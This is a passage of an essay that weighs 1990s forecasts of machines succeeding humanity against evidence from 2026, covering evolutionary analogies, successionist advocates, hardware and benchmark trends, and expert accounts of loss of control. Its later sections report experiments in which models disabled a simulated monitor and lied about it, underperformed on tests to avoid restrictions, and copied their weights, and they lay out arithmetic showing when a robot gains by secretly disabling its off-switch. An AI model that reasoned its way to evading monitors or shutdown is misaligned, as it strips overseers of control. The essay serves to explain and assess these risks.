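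The exchange was also slow. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collects 325 records of animals and plants that moved between the continents. The movements began sporadically about 23 million years ago, became continuous about 15 million years ago, and were most frequent in the last few million years, as the climate cooled and the isthmus closed. *In the Wake of Invasion* notes that a relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago, more than four million years before the main waves of migration.

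Moravec was right that the result was lopsided. More than half of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only about a tenth of North American genera have southern ancestors. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to test four possible explanations:

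- Northern mammals crossed to the other continent at a higher rate than southern ones.
- Northern mammals produced more new genera after they arrived.
- Southern natives died out faster.
- The north simply had more kinds of mammal to send.

They found no real difference in the rate of crossing. In the Pleistocene, the period that began about 2.6 million years ago, it was 0.65 per genus per million years going south and 0.60 going north, well within the margin of error. The immigrants didn't diversify significantly faster in the south either. But the natives died out much faster there. In the Pliocene, the period just before, native genera went extinct at a rate of 0.32 in South America and 0.18 in North America. The number of native South American genera fell by 52 per cent, which also left fewer southern mammals to go north.

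The order of events doesn't fit Moravec's account well. The number of immigrant genera in South America rose fourfold only in the Pleistocene, after native diversity had halved. His pouched tigers were sparassodonts, large native predators closely related to marsupials, and the last of them died out between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago. Palaeontologists had proposed that northern carnivores outcompeted them, but Carrillo and colleagues cite studies of when and where the two groups lived that don't support this. They conclude that the northern carnivores moved into a space that was already empty.

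In *No evidence for niche competition*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) compared the climates in which the southern sabre-toothed species and two northern ones lived. One northern species favoured a climate similar to the southern one's, but nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, where the southern species lived. The other northern species lived in South America, but mostly in different climates. The main comparison uses only 28 fossils, with uncertain dates and large geographic gaps, so it is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with several earlier studies.

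The northern immigrants may still have contributed to the extinctions. Native plant-eaters had not evolved alongside northern predators and may have been easy prey, and the immigrants may have brought diseases. The climate of southern South America was also becoming cooler and drier, and a meteorite struck the Argentine plains at about the time of one wave of extinctions. Carrillo told Azar (2020), in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, that the cause was probably a combination of these factors, and that the old account of less competitive southern mammals was "an oversimplified version of what happened". Carrillo also calls the reason for the southern mammals' disappearance an open question in *The puzzling history of South American mammals*.

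Moravec's analogy works only if competition wiped out the southern mammals, because in his forecast robot industries outbid people for the necessities of life and never have to attack anyone. If northern predators ate them, the matching forecast would be a war, which he wasn't predicting. Competition was a respectable explanation when he wrote, and his economic argument doesn't depend on it. But without the analogy, only the economic argument supports his forecast, and he had conceded that taxes could prevent the outcome.

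Even a sound example from nature would be of limited use, because people choose which machines to build, buy and copy, while nobody chose which mammals would cross the isthmus. Moravec's household robots, for example, evolve to please their customers. Something like natural selection could take over once machines copied themselves without permission, as he expected to happen in space, but somebody would first have to let them get there.

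The word "superior" is also a problem, because in biology it can mean merely that one species leaves more descendants than another in a given place. Drexler makes this point about gray goo in a passage that Joy reprints. He writes that replicators able to destroy all life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass, and that being superior in an evolutionary sense "need not make them valuable". Likewise, if machines displaced humanity, that would not show that they were more valuable than humans.

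### Pets, farm animals and horses

Warwick and Vinge both reasoned from how people treat animals to how machines might treat people. Their argument was that humans are much more intelligent than cattle and treat them badly, so machines, which will be much more intelligent than humans, will probably treat humans badly. But the difference in intelligence doesn't by itself explain how people treat animals. People pamper dogs and slaughter pigs, which are about as intelligent. Farmers keep cattle and not badgers because they have a use for cattle.

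How people treat an animal therefore depends mainly on what they want from it, and machines would have no use for meat or milk. But much of the harm people do to animals is a side effect of other aims, as when a builder drains a marsh to put up houses and harms the frogs living there. Almost any large project needs land, energy and materials, so a powerful machine might harm people in the same way, whatever its project was. This is the fair version of the inference, and it leads to the same conclusion as Bostrom's paperclip factories. It still assumes that the machine's goals leave people out, and people have at least some influence on what machines are built to do, which the frogs did not have on the builder's plans.

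Butler used the same comparison optimistically, because he expected machines to need people as people needed horses. In 1863, people kept most horses for work. When engines took over that work, owners bred far fewer horses and the population collapsed. Butler's reason for optimism was sound while people needed horses, but the later collapse makes the comparison a warning, even though the remaining horses are often well looked after.

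Kaczynski's "domestic animals" are different again, since their keepers are a human elite. He allowed that people kept this way might be happy, but complained that they "will most certainly not be free". His complaint is a judgement about how people ought to live and doesn't require a guess about what machines want. Moravec judged differently, and thought that hunter-gatherers and rich heirs had been content with little to do.

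### Minds without bodies

The image of robots as humanity's heirs assumes that the important part of a person is a pattern of information that can move from one material to another, since robots share no flesh with us. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticised this assumption in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Her example was a scene in *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, and removes each layer once it has a working copy. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient is supposed to have moved into the computer.

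Hayles traced the idea that minds are independent of their material to the cybernetics and communication theory of the 1940s and 1950s, when Claude Shannon defined information in a way that ignored both its meaning and the material that carried it. The definition suited telephone engineers, who had to transmit any message, but Hayles thought later writers had extended it to minds. She objected that information always exists in some physical form, and that human thought depends on the kind of body humans have.

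Moravec could accept that information needs a physical form, since he only claimed that a computer would do as well as a brain. The history of an idea also does not show that it is false. Hayles's point about bodies is more damaging to the belief that machines will inherit our values. Much of what people care about comes from being hungry, growing tired, raising helpless babies and expecting to die. A mind with none of these experiences might remember having held these values but feel no reason to keep them.

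### The apocalypse

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the popular books on robotics repeat the main beliefs of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The robotics writers divide the world into a bad part, which is mortal and biological, and a good part, which is mechanical and lasting. They feel out of place in the present world, expect a wholly different one soon, and promise its inhabitants new and better bodies. Geraci also thought these promises brought robotics public attention and funding.

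The books contain plenty of evidence for his reading. When Moravec explained why people who want unlimited minds must leave Earth, he wrote that the "garden of earthly delights will be reserved for the meek" and that those who would eat of the tree of knowledge "must be banished". Joy described the dream of robotics as restoring us to Eden. Kurzweil put the word "spiritual" in his title, and de Garis wrote openly of religious awe.

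The forecasts' resemblance to religious belief in an apocalypse can't refute them, though critics sometimes use it that way. Someone who longs for heaven can still graph computer speeds correctly, and the graph's accuracy depends on the speeds. The resemblance is also incomplete, because believers in an apocalypse wait for God to act, while these writers described something that engineers would build and, in Joy's view, could decide not to build.

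The pattern doesn't fit any one author very well either. A description of prophetic scenarios published by the Social Science Research Council lists, in order, a corrupt world, a prophetic warning, a period of suffering that usually only the worthy survive, and a climax in which the survival of humanity is at stake. Moravec and Kurzweil leave out the suffering, since they expected comfort to increase throughout. Joy and de Garis describe the catastrophe, but neither promises that anyone will be saved. The complete pattern appears only if one combines the optimists with the pessimists. Geraci's reading is more useful for explaining the tone of the books, and perhaps why readers who already knew the story accepted some of the weaker steps in the arguments.

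### Advocates of succession in 2025 and 2026

The images have lasted. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, defended succession in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
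2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps, though the last is open to the objection Whitby and Oliver had made to Warwick, that the most intelligent people don't rule human societies. That step also doesn't specify whose aims the machines would serve. If they did what their owners wanted, the owners would keep the power and the machines would not have succeeded humanity.

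Sutton also thought people should be proud of the change. He described a history of the universe in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now produces designed minds. He said that parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but that engineers will understand the minds they design. His claim about engineers is surprising, because the AI of 2025 got its abilities from training and researchers could explain few of them in detail. Patel worried that people were giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

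Sutton was more candid than Moravec or Minsky about the image of machines as children. He said it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because they aren't us. He is right that people can choose how to feel, but calling a machine a child won't change how it behaves, and most people would want to know how it will behave before deciding how to feel.

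Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to do it. He thought good parents don't plan a child's career but do try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, and that people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and expected children to go on developing values that seem strange to their parents. He thus kept the comparison of AI to children but gave up the claim that children inherit our values. He also wanted change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable.

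Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has organised a small movement around the phrase "worthy successor". Moravec used the same phrase in 1993, but only as one of two ways to describe the outcome, "depending on your point of view". The other was that humanity would have transformed itself into something new. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's definition, in which such a successor exceeds all of humanity in ability, intelligence and power to survive, "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from ability, a view Yudkowsky held in 1996 and later abandoned.

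In June 2025, Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* summarised a *Wired* report on a symposium that Faggella held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Only about 100 people attended, but some of them work on AI, and their opinions may affect what gets built.

Some guests on Faggella's podcast attach conditions to succession. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviewed Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The condition in the title is hard to verify, because no outward test can establish whether a machine is conscious, a point on which Searle and Kurzweil agreed though they agreed on almost nothing else. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave a different answer in Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered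 Civilization is the “Successor”*. As the title suggests, his successor is a whole civilisation made wiser with AI's help, so no one has to step aside.

Opponents often reject the choice between welcoming successors and resisting them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former US congressman, protested at an invitation-only meeting on worthy successors that AI could be "just a tool for us". In the article, Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose the "AI successionists". Samuel also discussed with the podcast host Sean Illing how the movement borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, much as Geraci had said of the earlier books.

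Other objections are more practical. A reader of the essay *The memetics of AI successionism* summarised its counter-arguments in slogans, including "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get" and "Let our children decide AI". The first means that a worthy successor might be a good thing, but nobody knows how to make one. The second is a reply to the successionists' favourite image, AI as humanity's children, since human children have a better claim to that description.

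Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, reverses the image in another way. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. An ordinary child would turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair, but humanity finds "true creatures", the powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems of the day. The image doesn't imply kinship, so it doesn't assume that machines share our values. But "creature" suggests a living thing with its own purposes, and Carson, who wants a tool, would say people still have a chance to prevent that.

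## The authors' dates set against 2026

Most of the 1990s writers gave dates, and several of those dates had passed by late November 2026. In the table, "open" means that the deadline lies ahead and the event hasn't happened, though the forecast may still be a poor one.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | When | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Personal judgement | Failed: nobody built one |
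| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend | Missed 2023; open to the end of 2030 |
| Moravec (1993, 1999) | Person-sized robots for almost any simple chore | By 2010 | Hardware trend and the retina | Failed: no such robot on general sale |
| Moravec (1993) | Robots that learn on the job, with work everywhere | 2010–2020 | Same | Failed: no such industry |
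| Moravec (1998) | Hardware equal to the brain in cheap machines | 2020s | Same | Met, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Moravec (1993) | Robots that simulate their surroundings and the people in them | 2020–2030 | Same | Open, but the earlier stages are late |
| Moravec (1999) | A robot with human intellectual abilities | By 2040 | Same | Open |
| Warwick's publisher (1997) | Robots as intelligent as humans | About 2007 | His small robots | Failed |
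| Warwick (1999) | Machines of about human intelligence | 2019–2029 | None stated | Open |
| Bostrom (1998) | Superhuman AI | By 2033 | Hardware and neuroscience | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999) | A $1,000 computer equal to a brain | 2019 | Law of accelerating returns | Failed, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Software of intelligence largely mastered | 2029 | Same, plus brain scanning | Open |
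| Joy (2000) | Intelligent robots | 2030 | Moore's law | Open |
| De Garis (2001) | A war over whether to build artilects | 2050–2100 | Trend in war deaths | Open |

Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave two deadlines and named calendar years to keep them from moving. His main forecast expired in 2023, and his outer limit, 2030, is about four years away.

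Warwick predicted in 1995 that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within fifty years. This forecast is too weak to score, since a chess computer arguably met it two years later.

Kurzweil's claim about the software of intelligence is almost as hard to test, but he also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, when one prediction market on such a test opened, forecasters elsewhere put the chance of an AI meeting the bet's terms before 2030 at about 88 per cent. Kurzweil could win the bet even if no one had worked out how the brain produces intelligence.

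### The hardware

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specification. That is about a hundred times Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power, ten times his second, and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Newer chips are faster, but some estimates are also much higher. Grace (2015), who checked Moravec's forecasts, cites one of 10¹⁸ for a simulation of the brain's network of neurons, which would take a thousand H100s. AI companies run tens of thousands of chips together, so on paper their largest installations exceed all these estimates.

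The units are different, however. Moravec used "instruction" to mean a basic step such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result at a chosen place in memory. An operation on the H100 is one multiplication or addition of numbers with about three significant digits. The chip approaches its advertised speed only when it does the same thing to large blocks of numbers at once, and it is much slower when a program's next step depends on each result. For most programs, 10¹⁵ of these operations therefore accomplish much less than 10¹⁵ instructions. The difference matters less for Moravec's example of the retina, because detecting edges mostly means doing the same simple arithmetic at every point of an image.

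Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting what ordinary buyers could afford, so price matters too. In a 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. He put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 2019 Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card cost about $1,200 and performed slightly more than 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. If those operations are a fair substitute for instructions, the hardware he predicted arrived slightly early. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2019, about 180 times the card's speed.

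Grace found that hardware prices up to 2015 were in line with Moravec's earlier projections. She also reports that by 2009 he had lengthened his forecast and expected computers to match the brain in another 20 or 30 years. But in 1999 he had already allowed 30 or 40 years, so his predicted date, between 2029 and 2039, did not change from 1999 to 2009.

### Whether ability followed

In his preview of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The largest computers are a good test of this, because they reached his estimate of the brain's computing power long before cheap ones did. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly his estimate, in 2005, twenty years earlier than he had expected factory supercomputers to reach it. It was no more intelligent than any other computer of its day. Software had lagged behind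 hardware, as Vinge had expected.

Robin Hanson questioned Moravec about this in March 1998. He wrote that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the field could advance greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers "and firing all the rest" (Hanson and Moravec 1998). AI companies later concentrated enormous computing power on a few projects, which produced the most capable systems of 2026, though the companies also hired more researchers. Computing power did matter a great deal, but people could not use the point at which computers matched the brain's speed to predict when the ability would arrive.

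Moravec came close to describing how companies would use that power. In the same exchange he said that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of data. He expected the first universal robots to run on the "frozen results of learning done on bigger computers", which would be about a hundred times as powerful as the robots' own. Companies now do something similar with language models, training them on huge installations and then running them on far fewer chips. The brain estimates of the 1990s covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, so they were a poor guide to the power needed to train one.

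Recent evidence suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that using AI in the research itself could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

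Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If METR is right, AI is now helping to improve AI, as Good expected. But Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and a doubling of speed with people still directing the work is far from the runaway improvement Good described.

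### Robots came second

Moravec was more seriously wrong about the order of events. In 1993 he expected robotics to make "the fastest progress on the hardest problems", with reasoning and language coming last. Instead, companies trained the most capable systems of 2026 largely on text and code. Such a system needs neither a body nor a simulated bathroom to explain that a running bath will overflow. Moravec had allowed that a purely verbal program might manage this if somebody gave it the right statements about bathtubs, but he thought a simulator could replace an unlimited number of such statements. He did not foresee that a program could learn them by itself from human writing.

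Text also had practical advantages. People had already produced an enormous amount of it, and computers can check many programs and mathematical answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to training that relies on such checks. There was no similar stock of data on handling the contents of a kitchen. Moravec knew somebody would have to collect it, and in 1999 he expected the job to take thousands of programmers and many robots.

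A shortage of computing power does not explain why his first generation of robots failed to appear. He had said that a person-sized robot able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish would need 5,000 MIPS. By 2009 he put an ordinary home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, in a passage that Grace quotes, yet nobody was selling such a robot. He was much more accurate about the simpler product he expected first, a small vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge, which is now an ordinary household appliance.

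Reliability is part of the explanation. In 1995 a vehicle built at Moravec's institute crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop. But Moravec reported that industrial customers wanted at least six months without trouble, and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over employees' feet or fell down the stairs. Such failures are harder to tolerate than a bad answer from a language model, which a person can ignore before it does any damage.

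Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving has held up well. It should have made him doubt his timetable, since the easier problem would normally be solved first.

### What AI could do in late 2026

The best recent scores on tests of general ability depend heavily on how the tester sets up the system. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software the test's organisers provide, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9 per cent and used about half as many actions per level as people did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning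 AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The organisers replied that even a perfect score would not prove this, because the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways the world is not, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

METR uses a measure closer to paid work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months. A steady doubling doesn't necessarily mean ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 systems on 228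 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

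OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The October figure was 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model but only 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code. Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's figures are compatible with OpenAI's, because a system can do half of the long tasks and still be unreliable on much shorter ones. They also show that no system is superintelligent yet, so Vinge's forecast remains unfulfilled.

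### The dates still open

Companies train language models on very powerful hardware without specifying exactly what each system does. This makes a Singularity more likely by the test Vinge proposed in 1998, though the test doesn't give a date.

The public forecasting site Metaculus combines the estimates of nearly two thousand volunteers. On 26 October 2026, its median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, the test for a general system includes robotics as well as conversation and coding, so some of the three-year difference probably reflects doubts about robots.

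The median for general AI has moved much more than the median for weakly general AI. In February 2026 the median for general AI was April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and it moved nearly two and a half years earlier over the next eight months. The median for weakly general AI, on the question Anthony (2020) posted, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had been October 2027 a year earlier and had barely changed. People who volunteer to forecast AI may also expect more of it than others do.

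Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, but their range runs from under 9 months to almost ten years. Adding the two medians gives January 2030. That would be within Vinge's limit and too late for Kurzweil's and Warwick's 2029, but the ranges are too wide for the sum to confirm or rule out any of these forecasts. Joy's intelligent robots, also due in 2030, would need unusually fast progress in the area that has lagged most. Bostrom's forecast runs to 2033. Moravec predicted a human-level robot for 2040, a date that seemed wildly early to many people in 1999 and is now later than the entire Metaculus range for general AI.

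## How later experts describe loss of control

Whether people would still be in charge when superintelligence arrived is a separate question from when it would arrive, and researchers now study it under the name loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

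This definition covers only one of the three claims that writers in the 1990s often treated as one, and it is strict. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended this, but it doesn't meet the definition because the developer could still change the chatbot or take it offline.

Other experts use a looser definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, describes loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By this definition, a system that its operators can't stop over a weekend is out of control even if they stop it on Monday. An episode that engineers can end within days doesn't meet the stricter definition. This difference explains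 some apparent disagreements. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Experts also disagree about whether a machine must take control for people to lose it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI would be sufficient, much as a flood can leave a council unable to run its town. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand control over. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, and discuss passive loss partly in a separate chapter on human autonomy.

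### Three conditions and the evidence for them

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The system must have abilities that could defeat human control, such as hiding what it does, planning over long periods and running copies of itself. It must also tend to use those abilities against human control. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a program that only answers questions about parcels can do little harm, whatever its aims. Warwick had based his argument almost entirely on the first condition.

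In February 2026 most of the evidence about loss of control came from laboratories. When researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after experimenters told them high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they still lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

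These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. An instruction to succeed at all costs encourages rule-breaking, and a person might respond to it the same way. The low test scores are more worrying, because developers rely on such tests to find dangerous abilities. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested.

Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People on both sides contributed to the report. Its senior advisers include Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped to write it. The report therefore records the disagreement and gives no probability.

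### The 1990s and the present compared

The table gives the most common answers from each period, though no single author held all of them.

| Question | In the 1990s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the danger? | Superior intelligence, or a race between countries or companies | A capable system with unintended goals and enough access, or people ceding decisions bit by bit |
| Must the machine be conscious or hostile? | Writers disagreed, and some described resentful machines | Neither is necessary |
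| Why might shutdown fail? | People depend on the machine, or it has a goal of survival | Shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, or people depend on it |
| Where do its goals come from? | Built-in laws, evolution, or the machine's own choice | Mostly training, which developers only partly control |
| How fast does control go? | Anything from hours to generations | Still anything from a sudden takeover to decades of erosion |
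| What should people do? | Accept it, merge with machines, sign a treaty or give up the research | Test, monitor and restrict systems, study alignment, and perhaps slow down |

Arguments about the dangers of AI now rarely involve consciousness. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and say that they assume nothing about experience in their definitions.

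Moravec recommended that humanity eventually hand over to machines voluntarily, whereas experts now list the wish for such a handover among the causes of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might direct a system to undermine human control because they think humans should have less control, or because they have grown attached to an AI and want to free it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

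The remedies are more technical than a treaty or an oath for scientists. Researchers look inside models for signs of unwanted behaviour, use some AI systems to oversee others, and read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. None of these methods is dependable yet. When developers penalised models for exploiting loopholes, some of the models learned to produce reasoning that evaded the monitors. A milder form of Vinge's objection to built-in rules also still applies, since companies under competitive pressure have a reason to cut back on safeguards that cost money or take time.

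### Why intelligence doesn't fix a machine's goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom generalized the idea behind his paperclip example into what he called the orthogonality thesis. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to an end, which can serve good or bad ends. As a small-scale example, if Deep Blue's designers had reversed the sign of its scoring function, the same chips would have searched for bad moves just as effectively.

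The claim is a reply to people who expect superior minds to be kind because they are superior. But it is a claim about what is possible, and almost any disaster is possible. Companies train models on human writing and reward helpful answers, rather than choosing goals at random. A model therefore gets its abilities and its aims from the same process, and the two could have a strong tendency to improve together. Because the claim is about all possible minds, it can't rule out that tendency in the few kinds that companies build.

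Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the level, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The researchers found this error by moving one coin, but finding every such error in a system that deals with the whole world would be much harder.

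### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) how a machine with an innocent goal could become dangerous. His example was a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown, breaks into other computers and gathers resources, because each of these helps it win at chess. Bostrom later developed the argument under the name instrumental convergence. It runs as follows:

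1. A system has a goal and chooses the plan most likely to achieve it.
2. It can do little for the goal after somebody switches it off.
3. For most goals, then, a plan that keeps it running does better than one that doesn't.
4. The same is true of plans that gain money, computing power or influence, and of plans that stop people from changing the goal.
5. So systems with very different goals will tend to do these things unless their designers give them a reason not to.

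Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance rises to 90 per cent, which gives it a reason to do so even if it feels no fear of death or resentment.

The argument is weakest when seeking power has drawbacks, because it shows only that power is useful, not that its benefits outweigh those drawbacks. In the same example, if the operators would notice a disabled switch half the time and scrap the robot, disabling the switch would lower the robot's chance of success to 45 per cent, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. Many tasks are also short, and a system that answers one question and stops would gain nothing from owning a bank.

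But these objections get weaker as machines improve. In this example, the robot benefits from disabling the switch once the chance of discovery falls below 20 per cent. A system could therefore behave well for years because misbehaviour wouldn't benefit it, and nobody could tell from its record when that would change. Companies also want agents that can pursue goals for days, which makes short tasks less typical than they were.

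### Asking for the wrong thing

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blamed loss of control on the usual way of building AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He imagined asking a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The system succeeds, but the chemical reaction it uses removes a quarter of the oxygen from the atmosphere. It does what people asked, but they had not specified that the air must stay breathable. People care about far more things than anyone can list, and nothing in the objective stops a powerful system from damaging whatever they leave out.

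Russell's solution was a machine that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. He and three colleagues had shown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) why such a machine might have reason to keep an off-switch. In their model, an action has a value U to the robot's owner. The owner knows U, but the robot doesn't. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is the average of U. If it waits, the owner will allow the action only when U is positive, so the value is U in those cases and zero otherwise. The expected value of waiting is therefore never lower than that of acting at once.

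For example, the action might have an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing damage worth 30. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, because the owner stops the action if it would be harmful.

The result depends on the robot's doubt and the owner's good judgement. Suppose instead that the robot is 99 per cent sure the action is good, and knows that its owner wrongly blocks three good actions in ten. Acting is then worth 9.6 and waiting about 6.9, so the robot would do better to ignore the switch. A machine much better informed than its owner could often be in that position, but it would be right to ignore the switch only if it had learned its owner's wishes correctly.

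A more practical objection to Russell is that engineers routinely correct bad objectives. Modern language models also interpret typed instructions as people intend, and would be unlikely to suffocate people because a request about the oceans was badly worded. But the objective used to train a model is much cruder, often a score for answers that human evaluators approve of. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, such feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

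### Losing control without a takeover

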